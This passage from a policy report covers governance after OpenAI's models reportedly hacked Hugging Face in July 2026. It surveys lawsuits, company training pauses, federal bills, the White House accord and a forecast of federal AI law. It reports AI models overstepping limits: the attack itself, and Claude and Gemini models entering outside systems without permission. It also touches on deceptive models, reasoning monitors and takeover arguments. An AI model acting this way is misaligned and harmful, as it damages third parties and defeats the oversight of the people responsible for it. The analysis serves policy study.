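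CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU's law, warns that seemingly minor disagreements over definitions can block legislation. After July, these disagreements also seem important to how the laws work once passed.

The clearest attempt to use existing law has come from private plaintiffs. Duball describes, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, a class action in San Francisco that accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law. The plaintiffs also appear to rely on SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying the models acted on their own. Prosecutors had to prove that Morris meant to break in. Intent will be harder to prove against a company whose staff did not know the break-in was happening.

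Lawsuits can still worry a company. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", Duball reports. But a court can only decide who pays for this attack, and would not set rules for future tests.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI acted before any government did. By 26 August it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for its latest models intended for release. It had also locked away the model that led the attack and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, although some research was slowly restarting.

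OpenAI also now requires a monitoring system to read the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in this kind of training or in evaluations. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

These measures are serious, and OpenAI says they have been costly and have delayed its research. They directly address what went wrong, since the safeguards on its public products had not covered these tests. But OpenAI decides when a pause ends, as Microsoft did with its development process, and nobody outside the company can penalise it for relaxing the 30-minute rule.

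Pressure to slow down also came from inside the industry. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office describes a House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as a direct response to that statement. The bill would require a federal centre to track how much AI research AI systems are doing themselves.

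Anthropic went further on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it is unclear how much it was a response to the events of July. Anthropic had already argued for a slower pace, and its decision, like OpenAI's pause, does not bind competitors.

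### Congress from July to September

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The bill was only a proposal, but very few of the earlier incidents had led to one so quickly.

A more detailed bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), came out the same day. Its text is time-stamped 10:56 a.m. on 22 July, and a bill that detailed could not have been written overnight. Its sponsors had developed it as part of a larger framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). They had released that framework, the 269-page Great American AI Act, as a draft on 4 June.

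The political debate had begun to shift even earlier. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, the Trump administration had mostly dismissed national security risks from AI and tried to override state safety laws. Lawmakers already had draft legislation when Hugging Face was attacked, just as they had radio bills before the Titanic sank.

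Senators took up the subject after the summer. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that members of both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Senator John Kennedy planned his own shutdown bill, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Senator Josh Hawley had another safety bill. But senators said none of these was advancing, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

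House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one that would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits. None had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, ranging from bans to help for the industry. Several rival drafts may be less useful than one, because each has supporters who would rather wait for their own version. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that consensus was "elusive" and that technology had made an earlier House task force's recommendations obsolete.

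### The September accord

President Trump opposed federal legislation and chose a voluntary measure. On 29 September he met technology executives at the White House and signed an executive order. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI agreed to a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the commitment.

The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking, and to pay for independent assessments. A board committee at each company would review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

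One argument for the accord is that it came quickly, 75 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. The nuclear industry took about eight months after Three Mile Island to set up its own inspection body. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start, and voluntary measures do sometimes lead to binding ones.

The nuclear body inspected every plant itself, but under the accord each AI company hires its own auditor, much as steamboat owners paid their boiler inspectors under the weak act of 1838.

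In the midterm elections on 3 November, Democrats won control of the Congress that meets in January, but the president will be the same. Bills still pending in the current Congress will lapse then, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

A month later the accord gained its first deadlines. The companies agreed them on 3 December with a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company must:

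- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a timetable for technical safety controls

By the end of January, each should also have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

The deadlines make it easier to notice when a company falls behind. But Stan points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing, and companies write their own standards. A firm could meet every December deadline without changing how it tests its models.

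### Is federal review voluntary?

The government also reviews new models under an executive order that Trump signed at the start of June, before the attack on Hugging Face. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes these reviews as voluntary.

In practice companies seem to have less choice. Schiff's bill, described below, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. In October, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that a draft law Anthropic was circulating could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it already was. Hashim evidently thinks officials already have some power to stop a release.

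These are brief remarks by writers who favour stronger regulation, and neither article describes a company that refused a review or released a model over officials' objections. Until a company does, nobody can be sure how far officials could enforce the request. A large developer would probably refuse only rarely, because it wants federal contracts and the goodwill of the White House.

Bank supervisors had more leverage when they issued their Y2K guidance, because they could follow it with binding orders. AI developers have no operating licence that a supervisor could restrict. The review therefore remains voluntary, although heavily encouraged, and it could weaken as quickly as the software attestation rule did if an administration lost interest.

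### Three bills compared

By early December, Hashim and colleagues had counted three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
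| Stage | Revised bill | Introduced 3 December | Draft text released 2 December |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main control | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Licence needed before release | Government safety standards |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. It would give the government more information and a way to stop a dangerous model, but no standards for deciding in advance what is safe enough. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill with Trahan, has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

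The MONITOR Act most resembles American medicines law since 1962, because a company would need approval in advance. Schiff had been working towards the bill since at least September. He called for truly independent monitors within AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), and introduced the bill 81 days later.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before it released them. Testing before internal use matters because the model that attacked Hugging Face was an internal one. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency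 power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. This would directly answer the question in the San Francisco lawsuit. Liability did little under the 1838 steamboat act, partly because many owners couldn't pay, but today's AI companies can pay.

Another provision would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. In effect, the regulator could ban fully automated AI research. No earlier bill had addressed this directly, according to Hashim and colleagues.

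The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is delay. Emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most duties would not apply for 18 months. If President Trump had signed it on the day the draft came out, those duties would have applied from June 2028, almost two years after the attack on Hugging Face.

Some delay is hard to avoid, because the government has to hire evaluators before it can put them inside companies. But incident reporting needs far fewer staff than testing, so the sponsors could start the reporting requirement much earlier, as the EU did with its Cyber Resilience Act.

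All three bills leave stronger state laws in place. This is a large change from June, when the draft Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but that overriding state laws made it harmful overall. The organisations that wrote to the Senate in September also asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, and Jacobs now describes her bill as "a floor – not a ceiling".

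The June draft improved on the state laws in one way. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that an event would not have needed to cause actual harm to count as a critical safety incident. A definition like that would fit the attack on Hugging Face much better. But the draft left out models that deceive their developers, the one category in California's law that might cover the attack now.

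### Europe, Britain and the states

The EU has not passed a new law in response to the incidents. Its power to fine model providers took effect in August, on a timetable set in 2024, and it has postponed other parts of the AI Act. On 7 May negotiators agreed to delay the duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the newsletter AI Central (2026). The technical standards weren't ready, the same problem that had delayed security rules for wireless devices.

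Britain has also relied mainly on promises. In early December several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, signed ten principles for responsible development that a charity had drafted. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* traces the principles to a meeting that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland about two months earlier. In October the government proposed an amendment to its cyber security bill that would help it learn about AI security incidents. The amendment could matter more than the principles if Parliament passes it.

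American states therefore have the most direct legal control over frontier developers, and California has the most experience. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI policy in the rest of the country and abroad. After the incidents, an obvious first step would be for the state's officials to explain whether an attack like July's has to be reported. They could do this without a new statute, and every large developer would know the answer before the next attack.

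### The response so far

No binding federal law had followed the attack on Hugging Face by 5 December 2026, so the case was still censored, with a lag of at least 142 days. Within 142 days of the Titanic's sinking, Congress had passed two binding acts. The table counts days from Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July and from OpenAI's on 21 July. "By" before a date means the event happened on or before that date.

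| Step | Stage | Date | Days from 16 July | Days from 21 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House shutdown bill and original FRONTIER Act | Proposals | 23 July 2026 | 7 | 2 |
| EU can fine model providers | Enforcement power, scheduled before the incident | 2 August 2026 | 17 | 12 |
| OpenAI's training pause | Voluntary measure | By 26 August 2026 | 41 | 36 |
| White House accord | Voluntary measure | 29 September 2026 | 75 | 70 |
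| Class action against OpenAI | Private use of existing law | By 30 September 2026 | 76 | 71 |
| Anthropic's training delay | Voluntary measure, not tied to an incident | 30 November 2026 | 137 | 132 |
| SAFE AI Act draft text | Proposal | 2 December 2026 | 139 | 134 |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | 3 December 2026 | 140 | 135 |
| Accord's first deadlines agreed | Voluntary measure | 3 December 2026 | 140 | 135 |
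| British principles | Voluntary measure | By 4 December 2026 | 141 | 136 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due in force, signed before the incident | 1 January 2027 | 169 | 164 |
| New federal rule on frontier developers | First binding rule | None by 5 December 2026 | More than 142 | More than 137 |

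## How likely are binding AI rules, and how soon?

There is roughly a 20% chance that a US federal statute will impose new safety duties on frontier developers by the end of 2027. This estimate is based on the record of past industries, adjusted using judgments about AI. Other defensible judgments give estimates from under 4% to about 50%. Much of the disagreement is about how an incident like the attack on Hugging Face affects politics.

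### Will a warning shot be enough?

Many politicians find AI catastrophe too abstract to act on. People who expect a warning shot to force action argue that a real event would change that. They can point to Chernobyl, and also to ChatGPT, which hurt nobody when it came out in November 2022 and reached 100 million users in two months. The Option Space recounts that thousands of researchers then signed open letters about AI risks, legislators amended the EU's AI Act, and several countries set up AI safety institutes. If a chatbot's release could prompt this response, they argue, an AI disaster should prompt a much stronger one.

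The attack on Hugging Face has had some of this effect. An advocate from the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, wrote in Fortune (2026) that lawmakers had stopped debating the subject "in the abstract", but admits a direct stake in seeing Congress act.

No binding treaty followed ChatGPT's release. *The Option Space* concludes that shocks tend to produce international agreements only if several conditions are already in place, including a capable institution, a ready solution and governments whose interests align. Few of these conditions exist for AI at the international level.

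Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want to stop the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), are more pessimistic. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy, survivable attempt first, so any disaster people could learn from would involve a weaker AI. They add that developers could draw the wrong lesson from such a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, companies might ask to move faster on AI for pandemic defence.

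Researchers who share this view have checked several kinds of incident against a list of conditions for effective action. The incident must come early enough and be sudden, vivid and unexpected. People must also blame AI for it, and it must cause a backlash against further development instead of enthusiasm for more.

An AI-designed pandemic would be sudden and vivid, but investigators might be unable to prove that AI was involved, and governments would want to use AI to fight it. A cyberattack on power or water would probably be easier to trace, but the obvious response would be to buy more AI for defence.

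It is unusually clear who was to blame for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI admitted that its own models were responsible. The attack was not very vivid, since most people never noticed any disruption. It caused some backlash, but only a limited amount.

The checklist is a good guide to whether an incident could stop the race to superintelligence, but an ordinary safety law requires much less. Elixir Sulfanilamide led Congress to require safety testing without the public first having to turn against medicines. Someone could therefore accept most of the MIRI argument and still expect a federal AI law.

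Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think that an incident will move people to act only if they already understand what it means. They expect others to be confused, blame the wrong cause or not care. The Therac-25 case supports this view, since the hospital in Yakima did not at first blame the machine for its patient's burns.

The earlier cases also support the campaigners' view that a proposal must be ready, but there is less evidence that the general public must be prepared. The Titanic's passengers and their families did not need to understand maritime radio, as long as some senators did. Another argument is that politicians may not need a disaster to act, because a catastrophic AI would threaten them too. That would be an unusual and strong motive for a safety law, but only for politicians who believe in the threat.

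Finally, some people worry that a shock will lead to the wrong response. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States invaded Iraq, which they call largely unrelated to the attackers. Some officials already wanted to topple Iraq's government, and the attacks gave them an excuse. Having a proposal ready speeds up the response, whether or not the proposal is good.

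In AI, for example, former White House adviser Dean Ball and forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that the review regime in President Trump's June order was probably "worse than nothing", according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier Model Releases*. Bullock had a similar complaint about the Great American AI Act because it would override state laws.

A weak law can also use up the political will for a better one. Congress took 14 years to replace the steamboat act of 1838 and 17 to replace the mine safety act of 1952. But waiting doesn't improve a law unless someone uses the time to work on it. The best protection against a bad emergency law is probably a good law written before the emergency, which is also what the campaigners want.

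### How AI scores on the predictors

The table applies the predictors from the earlier cases to the incidents of 2026. The last row adds the cost of the rule, which seemed to matter after Fukushima.

| Predictor | AI's score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Standing authority | Weak | No federal agency has clear power over frontier developers |
| Drafted rule | Strong | Three detailed bills, one of them descended from a draft that predates the attack |
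| Clear attribution | Strong | OpenAI admitted responsibility and shared transcripts |
| Identifiable victims | Weak | The best-known victim is a company |
| Concentrated industry | Strong | Six companies signed the White House accord |
| Industry support | Mixed | Developers want federal rules, but not all the ones on offer |
| Cross-border harm | Weak | One known breach in Australia, and no treaty body with power over AI |
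| Death toll | Weak | No known deaths |
| Cost of the rule | Mixed | Incident reports are cheap, but delaying a model is expensive |

The first two rows matter most, but they support opposite conclusions. The president has also limited how officials can use their existing powers. His June Executive Order 14409 asks companies to submit unreleased models for review up to 30 days before trusted partners get them but explicitly forbids mandatory licensing, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A binding rule will therefore probably have to come from Congress.

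Congress already has many drafts of AI rules. In September senators were also discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). But in the earlier cases, statutes usually passed quickly only when there was both a draft and a visible disaster, and AI has only the drafts. The closest match may be Log4Shell, after which the EU took almost three years to sign a law it had already announced.

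AI also differs from the older industries in four ways.

AI models change enough in a year that a law could be out of date before it applies, whereas a steam boiler in 1852 worked much as it had in 1838, so a late law still fitted it. But fast progress also gives lawmakers more incidents to react to. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases of Claude models getting into outside systems without permission during testing, and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were also investigating tens of thousands of cases of troubling behaviour, most of them presumably much less serious. The steamboat case shows that a series of accidents can lead to binding rules even when the first accident did not.

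Opponents of AI rules can argue that regulation would hand world leadership to China, which nobody could plausibly say about inspecting coal mines. The argument has some force if the rules slow only American companies. But the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Chernobyl conventions during the Cold War. LawAI has proposed a deal with China to get around this objection, though a treaty would be much harder to achieve than a domestic reporting law.

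Unlike the British shipowners who fought the lifeboat rules, OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed federal frameworks for AI. Anthropic's would involve testing modelled on aviation, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Scientists working on recombinant DNA also asked for restrictions, and got them within two years.

But the biologists did not ask for protection from stricter rules. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's framework went into far more detail about overriding state laws than about how to measure dangerous capabilities or who would assess them. A company may sincerely want regulation but prefer rules that cost it little.

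**There has been little visible harm so far.** The intrusions have mostly been technical events that specialists had to explain to everyone else. The law also has trouble recognizing this kind of harm. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that harm to "property" under the EU's act seems to mean damage to physical objects, so stolen credentials wouldn't count.

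### What the historical curve gives

The forecast question is whether, by 31 December 2027, a federal statute requiring companies to test, control or otherwise reduce the dangers of frontier models will become law, with a legal penalty for noncompliance. Laws that only require incident reports do not count, to match the rules in the historical sample. Executive orders, voluntary accords and laws that only override state rules do not count either.

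OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July 2026. By 5 December four full months had passed, and by the deadline 17 will have. In the historical sample, the share of incidents still without a rule was 0.800 after four months and 0.667 after 17. The chance of a rule by the deadline, given that none has arrived yet, is:

1 − S(t + u)/S(t) = 1 − S(17)/S(4) = 1 − 0.667/0.800 = 17%

Twelve of the 15 incidents had no binding rule after four months, and two of those 12 got one in the next 13 months: Elixir Sulfanilamide in month 8 and the Grand Canyon collision in month 17. With so few cases, the usual 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 2% to 48%, and it doesn't account for the fact that the cases weren't picked at random.

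The Grand Canyon case barely meets the deadline. An existing regulator made that rule by itself, while Congress took almost 26 months to pass its act. Only Elixir Sulfanilamide led to a statute in time, so the rate for statutes is one in 12, or 8%. That rate is the better starting point for AI because no federal regulator has clear authority to act alone.

Counting weaker duties, such as the free credit freezes after Equifax, raises the 17% figure for rules of any kind to 25%. Separately, starting from the Moselle and Farmington disasters instead of the first steamboat explosion and Monongah raises the 17% to 27%.

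### Adjusting for AI

Probabilities are easiest to adjust as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of one in 12 is odds of 1 to 11, or 0.091. Each adjustment multiplies the odds, and the last column gives the resulting probability.

| Step | Multiplier | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical curve, statutes only | | 0.091 | 8% |
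| Bills already drafted | 3 | 0.273 | 21% |
| Fast progress and repeated incidents | 2 | 0.545 | 35% |
| Developers ask for rules | 1.25 | 0.682 | 41% |
| Little visible harm | 0.6 | 0.409 | 29% |
| President's opposition and rivalry with China | 0.6 | 0.245 | 20% |

The multipliers are judgments, and the first matters most. In the earlier comparison of cases without standing authority, five of the six fast responses had a draft and none of the six slow ones did. That difference alone would justify a multiplier much larger than three, but historians remember drafts that became law better than drafts that failed. After the Equifax breach, for example, Congress had several bills and passed none of the important ones.

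The second multiplier allows for the chance that something worse happens before the deadline. The third is small because developers support some rules and resist others.

The multiplier could reasonably be below 0.6, since AI has caused little visible harm and Congress has rarely acted quickly without a disaster. But the second step already allows for the possibility of future harm, so a much lower multiplier would partly cancel that step.

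The final multiplier depends mostly on President Trump, who opposed federal legislation in September. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to reach the president, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both houses. Democrats will control the new Congress but will still need Republican votes. So far the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and Hashim and colleagues caution that this "does not equal passage".

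The multiplier is no lower than this because the administration has already gone from dismissing the risks to reviewing models before release in 2026, and because Trump might sign a law that overrode state rules in exchange for modest federal duties. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate's September draft combined a duty of care with such an override. A Democratic Congress is less likely to offer that trade.

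A sceptic could use multipliers of 2 for drafts, 1 for speed, 1 for developers, 0.5 for harm and 0.4 for the president and China, and get under 4%. An optimist could use 5, 2, 1.5, 0.8 and 1, and get 52%. Multiplying also treats the steps as independent, but they overlap. For instance, Anthropic's draft law is evidence of both a ready proposal and industry support.

The definition of a binding rule affects the estimate about as much as the judgments do. If a law that only required incident reports counted, two of the 12 historical cases would qualify instead of one, because Congress passed the credit freeze law within nine months of the Equifax breach. The same multipliers would then give an estimate of 35%.

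### When would the duties apply?

A similar calculation for rules in force gives a strange answer at first:

1 − S(17)/S(4) = 1 − 0.667/0.867 = 23%

This figure for rules in force is higher than the 17% for rules adopted, even though a rule can't apply before it is adopted. The discrepancy arises because Congress had passed its first radio act by month 4 in the Titanic case, but the duties applied only from month 5, so the in-force curve still counts that case as waiting. No AI law is similarly waiting to take effect. Restricting the sample to the 12 cases with no rule adopted by month 4 lowers the figure to 17%.

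| Deadline | Months since 21 July 2026 | Any rule adopted | Any rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2027 | 17 | 17% | 17% |
| 31 December 2028 | 29 | 25% | 17% |
| 31 December 2030 | 53 | 34% | 26% |

The first row shows no gap because both rules that arrived in time took effect almost at once. An AI statute would probably take longer. Most of the SAFE AI Act's duties, for example, would begin 18 months after it passed. For those duties to apply by the end of 2027, the president would have had to sign it by the end of June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

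A simpler law could take effect sooner. Given a 20% chance that a law passes by the end of 2027, if one in five such laws had a delay short enough for its main duties to be in force by then, the chance of that happening would be 20% × 0.2, or 4%.

The chance of a signed AI statute rises to 35% by the end of 2028, using the same multipliers. Over the equivalent period, two of the 12 historical cases had a statute, because the Grand Canyon act then counts. If the AI statute's duties began 18 months after signing, they would be in force by the end of June 2030. Assuming a one in five chance that lawmakers postpone or repeal them first, as the EU has postponed parts of its AI Act, the chance of duties in force by that date is 28%.

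### Forecasts and prediction markets

Public forecasts on US AI law are hard to compare with these figures. Most have a deadline at the end of 2026, and the available probabilities date from before OpenAI's admission or within days of it, so they don't show how forecasters have reacted since.

The question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* on Metaculus, a site that pools people's predictions, stood at 21% with 820 forecasters on or before 26 July 2026. Manifold's play-money market of the same name was at 26% in the spring. Under Manifold's terms, the law or order must introduce "at least one new AI safety requirement on any private entity", and the requirement must be "imposed on the basis of the model's general capability level". Incident reporting would therefore count, but a rule only for chatbots aimed at children would not.

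A stricter question traded at 9% on the real-money market site Polymarket on 3 June, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* To count, a new law had to ban some AI systems, limit how companies could train or use them, or require "mechanisms ensuring human oversight or involvement in their operation". Executive orders did not count, and neither did laws that only required reports or audits.

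These prices cover shorter periods than the 391 days from 5 December 2026 to the end of 2027. If a law were equally likely to arrive on any day, Polymarket's 9% over 211 days would become:

1 − (1 − 0.09)^(391/211) = 16%

That is close to the adjusted forecast of 20%. The same conversion turns Metaculus's 21% into roughly 40%. Some of that gap comes from executive orders, which a president can sign in a day and which fail more easily. Forecasters may also have expected more to happen over the summer than did.

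Another market, on the exchange Kalshi, was at 32% before the incident. A law restricting exports of AI products would also count under its rules, which are reproduced in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*. The market could therefore resolve to yes if Congress passed a trade measure against China that did nothing for safety.

The prediction market closest in subject was Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?*, at 35% in June. A yes required a statute or final agency rule aimed specifically at models with advanced hacking or biological abilities, such as one that made "pre-release vetting/testing" or a licence compulsory. Executive orders, draft rules and voluntary frameworks did not count. Few people had traded on it, so the 35% is weak evidence. One automated trader estimated 15% to 18%, reasoning that an agency would need to have published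 a proposal by June. It put the chance of a statute in an election year at about 3%.

Forecasts with later deadlines are older still. Metaculus asked whether a federal law, regulation or executive order "mandating safety checks for AI models" would arrive before 20 January 2029. The forecast was 35% in August 2025 (Metaculus, *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*, 2025) and 25% that November (Metaculus, *If Trump is elected president in 2024*, 2025). The adjusted forecast is also 35%, but for a narrower outcome, a statute by the end of 2028. That amounts to a higher forecast, as it should, because the Metaculus figures predate the attack, the three bills and the change of control in Congress.

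Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* lists two related markets that show how much wording matters. In early 2026 traders gave a 49% chance that the United States would require a licence to develop frontier models by 2028, but only a 16% chance that a regulator modelled on the FDA would exist by the end of 2027. Unless traders expected licences without a new regulator, or read "by 2028" as the end of that year, the two questions are similar enough that at least one of the forecasts is poor.

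The terms of a forecast about AI regulation have already decided one outcome. In May 2025 Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* explains that the act did not count because it regulates publication and not AI models. The RAND Forecasting Initiative had similar terms, requiring a law "substantively regulating AI development or restricting its use". Under strict terms, Metaculus forecasters were right to give a federal AI bill only a 1% chance of passing before 2026.

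One market, Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US*, does cover timing, but under its terms a law that takes effect and is later repealed still counts for every later year. The software attestation requirement after SolarWinds shows how much such a market could leave out.

In September the IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, wrote that the chance of a safety law before the November election "may be remote", and none passed. It also reported that Senator Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation into OpenAI's role in the attack. Such an investigation could produce the kind of public record that led to car safety rules in 1966.

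### Events that should change the estimate

Several dated events will make the 20% figure look too high or too low:

- **31 December 2026.** The six companies in the White House accord are due to have hired outside auditors. If one misses the deadline and nothing happens, the case for a law gets slightly stronger, perhaps by a point or two.
- **January 2027.** The new Congress meets and sponsors reintroduce their bills. Several Republican co-sponsors in the Senate would justify about 30%. New York's RAISE Act also takes effect, and its 72-hour deadline could bring more incidents to light.
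- **The summer recess of 2027.** If neither chamber has passed a frontier AI bill by August, the estimate should fall to about 10%. If one chamber has passed a bill with substantial Republican support, it should rise to about 40%.
- **December 2027.** Congress usually passes its annual defence bill around then and often attaches unrelated measures. This may be the last realistic chance before the deadline, so the text that negotiators publish should move the estimate close to 0% or 100%.

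The most important event, which has no scheduled date, would be an AI incident that killed people or shut down a service that millions use. This would be the visible disaster that the bills now lack, and it would be reasonable to quadruple the odds in response, raising the estimate from 20% to about 50%. The estimate should rise less if the incident came late in 2027, when Congress would have little time to act, or if nobody could show that AI was responsible.
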